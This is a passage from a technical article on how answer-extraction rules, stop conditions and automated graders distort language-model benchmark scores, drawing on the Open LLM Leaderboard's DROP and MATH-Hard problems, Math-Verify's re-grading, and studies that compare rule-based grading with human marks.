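Programs that run MMLU still differ. When Stanford launched a separate MMLU leaderboard in 2024, it scored every model on the letter it generated, because some companies' interfaces don't provide token probabilities. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, found scores up to 5 points away from those the developers had reported. They also had to add an instruction telling Anthropic's Claude 3 to answer with a single letter, because it responded to the standard examples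 with full sentences. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that averaging over all questions can give a score several points away from averaging over the 57 subjects. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), which combines records of 22 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM, warns that the records alone can't show whether the two sources measure the same thing.

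### DROP: a line break and a full stop

DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) tests whether a model can find facts in a passage and then count, sort or calculate with them. Soon after Hugging Face added it to the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, the maintainers noticed that most models scored below 10 out of 100, including many that did well on other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* deep dive found faults in both the normalization of answers and the rule for stopping generation.

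DROP's main metric is an F1 score, which combines two shares: precision, the share of the output's words that are in the reference answer, and recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the output. The program normalizes both texts before comparing their words. In Hugging Face's example the reference answer is "10" and the model's output is the following, where `\n` stands for a line break:

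`10\n\nPassage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360`

The model gave the right answer and then started a new passage, imitating the examples in its prompt. The program processed this output in four steps:

1. It split the text at spaces and hyphens. A line break is neither, so `10\n\nPassage:` stayed in one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, which turned this piece into `10\n\nPassage`.
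3. It rewrote every piece that was a number as a decimal. The reference "10" became "10.0", but `10\n\nPassage` is not a number, so it stayed the same.
4. It removed articles and cleaned up the remaining white space. Only now did "10" become a separate word, too late for the program to rewrite it as "10.0".

The output's words were then "10", "passage", "2011.0", "census", "recorded", "population" and "1001360.0". The reference's only word, "10.0", matched none of them, so a correct answer scored zero. The same happened to any numerical answer followed directly by a line break.

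If the program had split the text at line breaks in the first step, "10" would have matched, but the output would still have lost most of its credit. One of its seven words would have been correct, giving a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1, and

F1 = 2 × (1/7 × 1) / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25.

The other six words appeared because the Harness ended generation at the first full stop. A model that closely followed the pattern of the examples wrote its answer, a blank line and the beginning of another passage, continuing until it finished a sentence. Models that imitated the examples better could therefore produce more surplus words.

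The program stopped the model at a full stop, which is also the decimal point, so an answer of 12.25 was cut off after "12". The team behind Zeno, a tool for exploring model outputs, examined five models with Hugging Face and found that none had any decimal answers marked correct. Unlike in the usual case of missed credit, the complete answer was never in the output, so a person reading "12" couldn't have known whether the model was about to write 12.25 or 12.7.

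Hugging Face tried to repair the scores by cutting each saved output at its first line break and grading it again. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks, which suggests that the surplus text had caused much of the problem. But regrading could not restore the missing decimals. In 10% of cases, the reference was a decimal number and the output gave it correctly up to the decimal point, where it was cut off. Another 40% of the remaining outputs ended in a number that the stop rule might have interrupted. If "remaining" means the other 90%, these two groups make up 46% of the total, not counting outputs damaged by the normalizer. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples.

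The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP. A rerun would also have needed a new grader first, because the Harness followed the benchmark's official code very closely. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote a better version.

A stop rule that ended generation at the first colon had also distorted scores on GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the 2024 post that introduced the leaderboard's second version, acknowledges that the rule unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. Some of these models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero on GSM8K but then did decently on harder mathematics.

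Hugging Face had suggested the line break as a better stop signal for DROP, but it works poorly for models that reason before they answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes one, RedSage-Bench, that stops a model's output at the first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 writes a line break near the start of its reasoning, so the program stopped it before it gave any answer, and it scored 0.0%. Without the stop rule, it scored 85.9% on the same questions with the same extraction rule.

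### MATH-Hard: a required sentence

The second version of the leaderboard included MATH-Hard, the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH. The prompt contained a few solved problems, each ending with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." This wording comes from the paper on Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics. The extraction rule searched the output for that sentence, and a model that ended its answer any other way got no credit.

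Users noticed the effects within weeks. In July 2024 invalid-access, in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score*, pointed out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then one of the strongest open models, was listed at 2.72 out of 100, and another user suspected a parsing error. Later diegottt, in *Why is there a difference in the evaluation benchmarks*, compared a score of 80 on MATH, published by Alibaba's Qwen team, with a leaderboard score of 0. The problems weren't the same, since Qwen had used all of MATH and the leaderboard only the hardest level, but harder problems alone are unlikely to bring such a model down to zero. (The same user found 45.5 against 9.62 on GPQA, where the leaderboard's rescaling explains part of the gap. It subtracts the score expected from guessing, so 9.62 corresponds to about 32% correct.)

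The maintainers knew that answer format was lowering scores, and at first they defended the strict grading. In September 2024, SandInTheDunes asked them to check one of the Qwen scores (*Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*). They replied that the model gave good answers in the wrong format, and that following examples is "very important for users", for instance when they want data in a particular format. In October they gave ChuckMcSneed much the same explanation (*Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*), but added that they were considering a looser rule that would focus on mathematical ability.

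Their defense is a reasonable argument for measuring format compliance somewhere, but the leaderboard already did so with a separate benchmark, IFEval. A reader who saw 2.72 under the heading "MATH" couldn't know that the score mostly reflected whether the model had written the expected closing sentence. The maintainers also drew a conclusion the scores couldn't support. In their 2024 launch post, they observed that chat models sometimes scored considerably lower on MATH than their base models, and suggested that chat training could impair mathematical ability by making models too wordy. But a base model has mainly learned to continue text, so it tends to copy the closing sentence from the examples, while a chat model has learned its own way of presenting answers. The strict rule would produce a gap between the two even if they solved the same problems. This was the reverse of the problem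 on DROP, where models had lost points for continuing the pattern in the prompt.

### Re-grading 3,751 models

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the old grader with its own library, Math-Verify, and re-graded all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. Its post sorts the old grader's errors by the stage at which they occurred. One example of each:

| Stage | Model's answer | Old grader | Math-Verify |
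|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A sentence giving the sum of a geometric series as 7/9 | Found no answer | 7/9 |
| Symbolic parsing | A two-by-two matrix of fractions | Could not convert it | The matrix |
| Comparison | `k = 1`, with the reference `1` | Not equal | Equal |

The first answer failed because it wasn't in the required sentence. The second failed because the old grader's parser couldn't handle matrices. The grader read the third answer but didn't treat "k = 1" and "1" as the same solution. Relaxing only the extraction rule will therefore recover the first kind of answer but not the other two.

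Math-Verify goes through the same stages with more alternatives at each. The answer doesn't have to be in a particular sentence. By default, Math-Verify returns the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression, so it keeps searching past strings that make no mathematical sense. Before the conversion, it repairs and simplifies the text. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the malformed `frac13` becomes 1/3, "10 cm" becomes 10, "10%" becomes 0.1 and "x = 1" becomes 1.

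Math-Verify starts with the tests that need the least computation. It checks whether the answer and the reference are identical strings, then whether the expressions have the same structure apart from the order of terms, as a + b and b + a do. For numerical expressions, it also checks whether the values agree to a set precision and whether their difference simplifies to zero. For example, the answer 7√0.5 and the reference 7√(1/2) are different strings, but both evaluate to about 4.95, so Math-Verify marks the answer correct. The old grader had no such numerical test and marked it wrong. Math-Verify compares matrices and finite sets element by element.

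If the reference is the interval (1, 2) and the model answers 1 < x < 2, Math-Verify marks the answer wrong by default, although the two describe the same numbers. When a problem asks the model to solve an inequality, a grader that accepted inequalities could give credit to a model that merely copied the question. The library's developers chose to reject some correct answers to prevent this, and users can turn the restriction off.

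### What changed in the rankings

The models gained credit for 61 more problems on average, or 4.66 points, but the gains were very uneven. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. Hugging Face attributes the DeepSeek gains to answers inside `\boxed{}`, which the old grader could not extract. Average gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where some models gained nearly 90 points. Hugging Face thinks these subjects benefited most because their answers are often sets or matrices.

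The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed substantially. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top, and almost all the models directly below them were Qwen derivatives. On the overall leaderboard, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more. The overall score was the average of six benchmarks, so a gain of 30 points on MATH-Hard added only 5 points to it, but thousands of models had similar scores, so 5 points was enough to overtake many of them.

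These results show that a grader's errors don't average out over a large number of models. The old grader missed far more correct answers from some families than from others, because models that share training data or a parent model tend to write answers in the same way. Adding more Qwen derivatives to the leaderboard would have repeated the error, and adding more problems wouldn't have removed it either. With 1,324 problems, the random error of a score is at most about 1.4 points, but that figure doesn't include errors from failing to parse correct answers.

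### Why higher scores don't validate the new grader

Hugging Face wrote that Math-Verify "completely fixed" the listed problems. It did not report a comparison with human grading, and the rise in scores can't replace one. With the symbols used earlier, where a is the model's true accuracy and r and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the grader credits, a change of grader changes the score by

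ΔS = a·Δr + (1 − a)·Δf.

The first term is missed credit recovered and the second is false credit added, but the leaderboard shows only their sum. If a model solves 20% of the problems, a rise of 4.66 points could mean that the new grader accepts an additional 23% of the model's correct answers, or that it accepts an additional 6% or so of the wrong ones.

The first explanation is much more plausible for most of the gain. Anyone can check that the old grader was wrong about the published examples, and the model families that gained most were known to box their answers, which the old rule couldn't handle. The scores in the library's documentation offer further support. On MATH, it lists 8.02% with the Harness, 12.88% with the Qwen team's grader and 13.28% with Math-Verify. It presents the highest score as the most accurate, which doesn't follow, because a grader that accepted every answer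 would give a score of 100%. But two separately written graders came within half a point of each other and far above the Harness, which suggests that the Harness was the outlier, although the two could still share some errors.

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* also had faults at the time. Its release notes show that it merged separate boxed answers until 4 February 2025, ten days before the announcement. If a model boxed 1 and then boxed 2 as a correction, the library read the answer as "1,2". Updates on 18 and 27 February fixed errors in handling equals signs and decimal commas. The announcement doesn't state which version graded the leaderboard.

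Other researchers have since found correct answers that Math-Verify rejects. A manual audit in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found a case where it did not match `\dfrac{1}{4}` with `\frac{1}{4}`, two LaTeX commands that print the same fraction in different sizes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that the library has trouble with disjoint ranges and with problems with several valid tuples as answers. Rejecting correct answers remains the main error of rule-based math graders, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), although looser extraction can also give credit to wrong answers.

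The corrected scores were also hard to reproduce. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a forum post from April 2025, a user ran AceMath-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-Hard with the latest public version of the Harness. Across the seven subjects, 392 of 1,324 answers were marked correct (29.6%), and the user could not reconcile these results with the leaderboard. This may be because the public Harness graded answers differently from the leaderboard's updated software.

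By then the leaderboard had closed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) records that it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, with 4,576 models listed in its second version. That paper is one of many that use the leaderboard's data to study what benchmarks measure. The date of the data matters for such work because a copy made before 14 February 2025 has the old grader's MATH-Hard scores. A low score from that grader can mean either that the model was weak at mathematics or that it left out the sentence the grader expected.

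## Studies that grade the same answers in several ways

Hugging Face's re-grading raised many scores, but without human marks it couldn't show how much of the rise was deserved. Other researchers have run two or more graders on the same saved outputs and asked people to mark at least a sample. Any difference between the graders' scores then comes from right answers marked wrong or wrong answers marked right, and the human marks show which grader agrees more closely with people.

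### Extraction losses and comparison losses

The largest of these studies, *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered multiple choice, context extraction (finding the answer to a question in a given passage), and mathematics with free-form answers. Every prompt asked the model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. The rule-based grader took the text after those words. It compared option letters exactly, mathematical answers with Math-Verify, and extracted answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

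Another model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Super-v1.5, produced the reference labels from the question, the output and the correct answer. Eleven people also labeled a random sample of outputs, and 97.5% of their 3,212 labels matched Nemotron's.

The study divides each model's loss into two parts. A parsing loss occurs when an output is labeled correct but the rule finds no answer in it. A matching loss occurs when the rule finds an answer but the comparison wrongly rejects it. The matching figure subtracts wrong answers that the comparison accepts. The table gives the difference in points between the rule-based score and the score from the labels, with the parsing and matching parts in parentheses.

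| Model | Multiple choice | Context extraction | Open mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 (−0.9, −22.3) | −21.0 (−4.0, −17.0) | −5.4 (−0.8, −4.6) |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 (−1.1, −0.1) | −18.4 (−0.1, −18.3) | −30.4 (−29.0, −1.4) |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 (−0.1, +0.2) | −28.7 (0.0, −28.7) | −10.8 (−1.1, −9.7) |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 (−0.5, −2.7) | −20.2 (0.0, −20.2) | −12.0 (−5.3, −6.7) |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 (−0.5, −23.3) | −25.1 (0.0, −25.1) | −10.3 (−2.6, −7.7) |

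Llama-3 70B lost an average of 30.4 points across five mathematics benchmarks, 29.0 of them because the extraction rule found no answer. MATH alone accounts for almost half of the average loss. On MATH, the rule failed to extract an answer from 92.1% of the 70B model's outputs, compared with 18.5% of the 8B model's, and the 70B model lost 73.1 points.

Qwen-3 32B shows the opposite pattern. On multiple choice, the rule found an answer in nearly all its outputs, but the comparison rejected many correct ones. As a result, the model lost 23.8 points and fell an average of 17.6 places among the 36 models. On GPQA it lost 38.6 points and fell 26 places. Gemma-3 27B lost no points on multiple choice and rose an average of 4.7 places because other models fell.

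The paper doesn't show what Qwen-3 wrote. But the extraction pattern accepts any text after "Final answer:", so it would extract `**C**` or "C) Paris" in full, and neither exactly matches the reference "C". MMLU-Pro's own pattern would have failed to extract `**C**` at all. Whether a bold letter counts as a parsing loss or a matching loss therefore depends on the evaluator's pattern. When the pattern is loose, a high parse rate doesn't mean that most correct answers earn credit.

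One of the paper's experiments supports this. It tested the proposed grader, a small classifier with 210 million parameters, trained on Nemotron's labels. Using the classifier only on outputs where the rule had found no answer raised agreement with the labels on multiple choice from 88.8% to 90.5%. Using it on every output raised agreement to 97.7%. The classifier's agreement is probably somewhat inflated, because Nemotron supplied both its training labels and the labels used to assess it. Regrading only the unparsed outputs achieved less than a fifth of the improvement from regrading all of them.

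### Truncated outputs and labels from another model

*BERT-as-a-Judge* limited each output to 2,048 tokens, which is short for hard mathematics. The limit affects the parse rate more than it affects the measured losses, because an output that stops before the answer usually gets no credit from either grader. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the rule found no answer in half of Qwen-3 32B's outputs. The parsing loss was only 6.7 points, or two problems, because the other 13 outputs without a parsed answer were also labeled incorrect or incomplete.

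Truncation can't explain most of Llama-3 70B's loss on MATH either. The rule failed to parse 92.1% of all outputs, and 71.5% of all outputs were unparsed but labeled correct. So about 78% of the unparsed outputs contained the right answer, and the token limit can account for at most the remaining 22%.

Some other results are harder to trust. The rule could read only two of the 30 AIME 2024 outputs from Mistral's Ministral-3 14B, yet Nemotron marked 15 of the other 28 correct. Nemotron could see the reference answer, so it may have credited unfinished solutions that had reached the right number without settling on it. The human sample doesn't rule this out. People and Nemotron agreed on 98.7% of the AIME 2024 sample, but the models solved only about 20% of these problems on average, and plainly wrong answers are easy to agree on. The 3,212 marks also can't confirm any single entry, because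 there are only about six for each combination of model and benchmark. They do support the averages, since an error rate of 2.5% is far too small to produce losses of 20 or 30 points across many benchmarks.

The rule-based grader may also be stricter than the ones evaluators normally use. In one published example, a Falcon-3 model ended its solution with "Final answer:" and `\boxed{45}`, and the grader marked it wrong although the reference answer was 45. Math-Verify normally reads boxed answers, so the study may have passed the text to the library in a form it could not convert. Matching lowered the MATH scores of most of the stronger models by 20 to 27 points. If this fault was common, a correctly configured Math-Verify would have recovered many of those points.

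### Human marks on untruncated outputs

An appendix to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on an open model for European languages, describes a smaller comparison that avoids both the token limit and the borrowed labels. The report shares two authors with *BERT-as-a-Judge*. Three models answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, writing up to their maximum length, and a human annotator marked all 1,200 outputs. The prompts asked for "the answer is X", and the team took its regular expressions from the developers of another model, Apertus.

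| Benchmark | Model | Regular expressions | Human | Share of correct answers credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 84 | 89 | 0.94 |
| | Qwen-3-32B | 79 | 85 | 0.93 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | 56 | 66 | 0.85 |
| | Qwen-3-32B | 59 | 73 | 0.81 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 59 | 59 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B | 57 | 92 | 0.62 |
| | Qwen-3-32B | 59 | 90 | 0.66 |
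| | Gemma-3-27B | 82 | 93 | 0.88 |
| GPQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 42 | 50 | 0.84 |
| | Qwen-3-32B | 54 | 62 | 0.87 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 46 | 1.00 |

The last column divides the regular-expression score by the human one. This gives r from the accounting formula only if the regular expressions credited no wrong answers. The report doesn't say so, but its figures allow a check, because it also gives the correlation between the two sets of marks. If every answer that the regular expressions credited was correct, the correlation must be

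√( S(1 − a) / (a(1 − S)) )

where S is the regular-expression score and a the human one. Any false credit would lower it. For Llama on GSM8K the formula gives √(0.57 × 0.08 / (0.92 × 0.43)) = 0.34, which is the published value. It reproduces the other eleven correlations as well. Judged by the human marks, then, the regular expressions gave no false credit on any of the 1,200 outputs, and every error was a correct answer marked wrong.

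The report highlights MMLU, where Gemma leads Qwen by 80 to 79 under regular expressions and trails it by 80 to 85 under human marks. Neither difference shows which model is better at MMLU, because the first is a single question and the second is about one standard error. Judged by the human marks, the regular expressions missed six of Qwen's correct answers and none of Gemma's. The distortions are larger on the other benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a tie at 59 became a 14-point lead for Qwen under human marks, about two standard errors. On GSM8K, Gemma's 25-point lead over Llama shrank to a single point.

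Llama and Qwen lost over 30 points on GSM8K, even though its answers are plain numbers, but no more than six on MMLU. The report's regular expressions missed variations such as bold, italic and boxed text. If the models' training taught them to box the results of calculations, that could explain the difference.

### Prompts that leave the model free to write

How much freedom a prompt gives also affects how well a grader can read the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) gave eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions under four prompts. One asked only for the correct answer, one for reasoning followed by "Answer:" and a letter, and one for "Answer:" and a letter alone. The fourth showed five worked examples. Four doctoral students then read 1,000 outputs from MMLU-Redux, 250 for each prompt, and recorded which option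 the model had chosen, if any. They didn't know which model had written an output or which option was correct.

The table shows how closely each automatic method agreed with the students, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is multiplied by 100 here, so 100 means perfect agreement. xFinder is a pair of language models that other researchers fine-tuned to extract answers.

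| Method | No format requested | Reasoning, then a letter | Letter only | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Option probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Students with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

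When the prompt fixes the format, 18 regular expressions extract answers about as well as a model with 8 billion parameters. Both do worse when the tested model reasons before answering, although the students still agree with one another almost perfectly. This is partly because some outputs contain no clear answer. The students found no clear answer in 29 of the 250 reasoning outputs, ten of which had hit the 512-token limit, but in only five of the outputs that consisted of a letter. xFinder often names an option in such cases, which is an error of lenient grading.

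These disagreements can change the result of an experiment. Researchers often ask whether a model does better when it reasons before answering. The full MMLU-Redux results allow that comparison under each method:

| Model | Regular expressions: letter only → reasoning | xFinder: letter only → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2 → 38.8 | 44.3 → 44.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.1 → 37.7 | 43.3 → 43.7 |
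| Mistral-7B | 57.4 → 53.0 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 → 75.2 | 72.1 → 75.8 |

Reasoning seems to lower the first three models' scores by four to five points when answers are extracted with regular expressions, but makes almost no difference when they are extracted with xFinder. Qwen2.5-7B and the four models not shown score higher with reasoning under both methods. xFinder is less reliable on reasoning outputs, so the small remaining differences mean little, but its results match the students' more closely than those of the regular expressions do.

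Reasoning models make extraction even harder. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3 and two models with 8 billion parameters from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The order of the Qwen3 models on MMLU depended on the extraction rule. The 8B model came first and the 14B model last under a rule that looks for phrases such as "The answer is", but the two swapped places when the rule accepted more phrasings. Another rule took the last single capital letter from A to D, and in one output that was the "C" of a unit of measurement.

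Their alternative is to ask the model again. They give it the question and its own reasoning, add the word "Answer:", and read off the most probable option or a short reply. They call this Answer Regeneration. On GSM8K it changed the scores as follows:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict phrase | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Flexible rule | 33.3 | 19.3 | 69.2 |
| More phrasings | 89.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 |
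| Format requested in the prompt | 93.5 | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| Answer Regeneration | 95.0 | 91.1 | 76.0 |

Under the flexible rule R1-Llama-8B scores twice as high as Qwen3-32B, and under Answer Regeneration it is 19 points behind. (The fourth row involves a changed prompt and therefore new outputs, so it isn't a pure comparison of graders.)

Answer Regeneration isn't pure re-grading either, because the second call could solve the problem again. Jo and colleagues tested this by having much smaller models produce the final answer from larger models' reasoning, and the results suggest that the second call mostly extracts an answer already there. Qwen3-32B scored 86.5% on MMLU when Llama-3.2-1B produced the final answers, against 87.1% when Qwen3-32B produced them from its own reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B can't have reached that score by itself, since Molfese and colleagues measured it at under 50% on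 MMLU-Redux. But a strong second model may add some correct answers of its own, since R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it produced the final answers from its own reasoning and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B produced them.

Jo and colleagues also hand-checked 300 outputs on which the rules and the second call disagreed, and the second call matched the human reading far more often. Their other argument is that the new scores rank the three Qwen3 models by size, as expected, since larger models usually do better. This is weaker evidence, because a grader that favored the largest model would produce the same order.

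Extraction rules also transfer badly from one evaluation to another. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3-32B at 79.8% on MMLU-Pro. Jo and colleagues got 63.0% when they applied the firm's extraction rules in their own setup, and 77.0% with Answer Regeneration. They had not used the firm's detailed prompts, so the model was less likely to answer in the format the rules were written to match.

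### Letters, numbers, expressions and passages

An option letter can be written in few ways, a whole number in a few more, and a mathematical expression in unlimited ways. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows the difference by running three graders over the same Qwen3 outputs, eight per problem. The prompt specified a last line with "Answer:", but Qwen3 was trained to use `\boxed{}` and often wrote only the box.

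| Grader | 8B, MATH-500 | 14B, MATH-500 | 8B, AIME 2024 | 14B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the "Answer:" line, compares text | 18.55 | 35.05 | 5.00 | 2.08 |
| Also reads `\boxed{}`, compares text | 78.15 | 71.73 | 73.33 | 76.67 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35 | 94.53 | 75.83 | 80.00 |

Reading the answer from the box makes the largest difference in every column. Math-Verify then adds 18 to 23 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, but only about three on AIME 2024. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so comparing the text is nearly always enough once the answer is extracted. MATH-500 answers include fractions, roots and polynomials. In the post's examples, text comparison rejects 2√2 when the reference is √8, and ½(p − q) when the reference is (p − q)/2.

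The post attributes the entire gain from the last step to symbolic comparison, but Math-Verify also has its own extraction rules, so some of the gain may come from finding more answers. Nobody graded these outputs by hand, so it is unclear how many of the additional answers marked correct were actually correct.

The measured effect of further training also depends on the grader. The post's author had trained both models to shorten their reasoning. On MATH-500, the 8B model's score rose from 18.55 to 84.97 with the first grader but fell from 96.35 to 93.00 with Math-Verify. After training, the model began ending its responses with a plain "Answer:" line and no box. The first grader looks for that line, while Math-Verify failed to read some of the answers in it, such as the word "north". Adding a second pass that reads the line recovered 3.2 points for the trained model and at most 0.7 for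 the original. With both passes, the apparent decline shrinks from 3.4 points to less than one.

Grading by comparison with a reference lowers scores most when the answer is text taken from a passage. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, all 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with a breakdown in the main results lost between 12 and 31 points on context extraction, even when the rule found an answer every time. Like DROP's F1 score, ROUGE-L penalizes surplus words. If the reference has two words and the model answers with a seven-word phrase that contains both, the usual form of ROUGE-L gives 0.44. The study's default threshold is 0.5, so the answer would count as wrong. However, the prompt asked for the exact words from the passage, so part of the loss comes from models not following that instruction.

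Language made only a small difference to the grading of multiple-choice letters in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. On MMLU in English and 11 other languages, the paper's regular expressions agreed with the reference labels at rates ranging from 86.4% of outputs in Vietnamese to 89.8% in English. Graders are more likely to misread numbers, because many languages use the comma as a decimal mark. A grader that deletes commas so that "1,000" matches "1000" will also turn the German number "3,5" into "35".

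Lists combine these problems because every item has to be readable and in the right place. In the linguistics olympiad contest, light format repairs raised one Claude Opus run's score by 14 points, which is the clearest evidence here that format still affects the scores of strong recent models. Runs that were already clean gained nothing, so the losses depended on how each run laid out its answers, and other strong models may have lost nothing.

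### High format compliance and large losses

A high match rate does not rule out a large loss in score. Nowak and colleagues found match rates of over 95% for most of their models, and the data in *BERT-as-a-Judge* are consistent with that figure. On MMLU, the rule in *BERT-as-a-Judge* found an answer in more than 97% of outputs for 28 of the 36 models, and the other eight all have 3 billion parameters or fewer. But 13 of those 28 models still lost at least five points, and nine lost at least ten, almost entirely because the comparison rejected what the rule had extracted.

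The two studies count different things as a match. Nowak and colleagues' extraction step must return one of the answer options, so a correct answer that matches their pattern is unlikely to be marked wrong because of its format. Their 95% parse rate is therefore good evidence that missed credit was small for most of their models. The same rate would be much weaker evidence under a rule that accepts any text after "Final answer:".

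Model size explains the parsing losses on multiple choice fairly well, because the models that leave out the requested phrase are mostly small, but it doesn't explain the matching losses. On multiple choice, matching losses grew from 2.7 points for Qwen-3 4B to 23.3 for Qwen-3 32B, but fell from 22.3 points for Llama-3 8B to almost nothing for Llama-3 70B. Gemma-3 lost practically nothing at any size. These differences probably come from the answer styles each model learned in training, and an evaluator can't predict them from a model's size or general ability.

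The comparisons with human marks cover only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. The contest result shows that larger and newer systems can still have large losses on structured lists, but it gives no reason to expect similar losses when they only have to name a letter in a format the prompt specifies.

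## How lenient grading gives credit to wrong answers

In the *EuroLLM-22B* comparison, regular expressions missed many correct answers but credited no wrong ones. Evaluators can recover the missed answers by adding looser rules or by having a language model read the outputs. Either change can also credit wrong answers, which raises the score just as recovering correct ones does.

### The last letter and the random guess

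*MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a program that looks for "answer is" and a letter, then for "answer:" and a letter. If both searches fail, it picks one of the options at random. The grading code that Nowak and colleagues quoted in 2026 has another pattern before the random guess:

`\b[A-J]\b(?!.*\b[A-J]\b)`

Here `\b` marks the edge of a word, so `\b[A-J]\b` matches a capital letter from A to J that stands alone. The rest of the pattern rejects the match if another such letter follows. The program therefore takes the last standalone letter, which may not be an answer at all:

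| End of the output | Letter extracted |
|---|---|
| `The answer is **C**` | C |
| `The answer is **C**. I hope this helps.` | I |
| `I can't settle this without more data.` | I |
| `The reaction releases 45 J.` | J |

In the second line, the lenient rule extracts I from a polite closing remark instead of the correct C, so lenient grading can also mark a correct answer wrong. The last two outputs name no option, but they earn credit whenever the extracted letter is correct, about one time in ten if the correct answers are spread evenly.

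*DiversityMedQA* (2024), a study of demographic bias in medical diagnosis, leaves the letter I out of its answer-matching pattern. This works because its questions only have options A to D, but it wouldn't work for MMLU-Pro, where I can be an option. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a custom MMLU-Pro parser with an exception for "A: Let's think step by step", where the A stands for "answer". Such exceptions only help with phrases the evaluator has already noticed.

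When the program can't read an answer and guesses at random, it is right about 11% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where 83% of the questions have ten options and the average is 9.47. Compared with counting unread outputs as wrong, this adds about 0.1 points to the score if the program guesses on 1% of outputs, 1.1 points at 10% and 5.5 points at 50%. A model that returned only blank text would score about 11% instead of zero.

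Having the program guess when it can't read an output also doesn't make up for the credit a model loses on correct answers. If the program can't read 25% of a model's outputs, and 70% of those are correct, the model loses 17.5 points. Guessing returns fewer than three points, some of them for wrong answers.

Probably few outputs reach the guess, because most English text contains a standalone "A" or "I". Nowak and colleagues' adapted code replaces the guess with the last sentence of the output. It used that step for 17.1% and 9.8% of the outputs of two DeepSeek models, and for less than 4% of the outputs of the other eleven models. The adapted patterns match an option's wording instead of its letter, so these rates don't apply to MMLU-Pro's own code.

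### The last number and outputs with several answers

Graders for arithmetic often end with a similar fallback. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, extracts GSM8K answers by trying the text after `####`, then the last boxed value, then a phrase such as "final answer is", then a number with grouped digits such as 12,000, and finally the last number anywhere in the output. For multiple choice, it falls back on the last letter from A to D, then on a digit from 1 to 4, which it converts to a letter. If nothing matches, it counts the output as incorrect.

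If the correct answer is 12 and a model ends with "Maya has 15 eggs left, which is more than 12," the last-number rule gives it credit. An unrelated number is much less likely to match by chance than an unrelated letter, which is right 25% of the time with four options. But the numbers in a worked solution aren't random, since they include intermediate results and figures from the question. An output that hits the token limit may also stop at the right number before the model has finished. On Verma's GSM8K outputs, the last-number rule credited 33 more answers than the `####` rule, but without human grading we can't tell how many of those were the model's final answers.

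Some outputs state more than one answer, such as "The answer is B. On reflection, the answer is C." Taking the last match treats the second statement as a correction, which is usually reasonable. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) instead falls back on counting all standalone option letters and taking the most frequent. This can select an option that the model mentioned repeatedly to reject it, and it also counts the article "A" at the start of a sentence as an option letter. The most lenient rule accepts any output that contains the correct answer, so a model could get full marks by listing every option.

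### Extractors that invent or change answers

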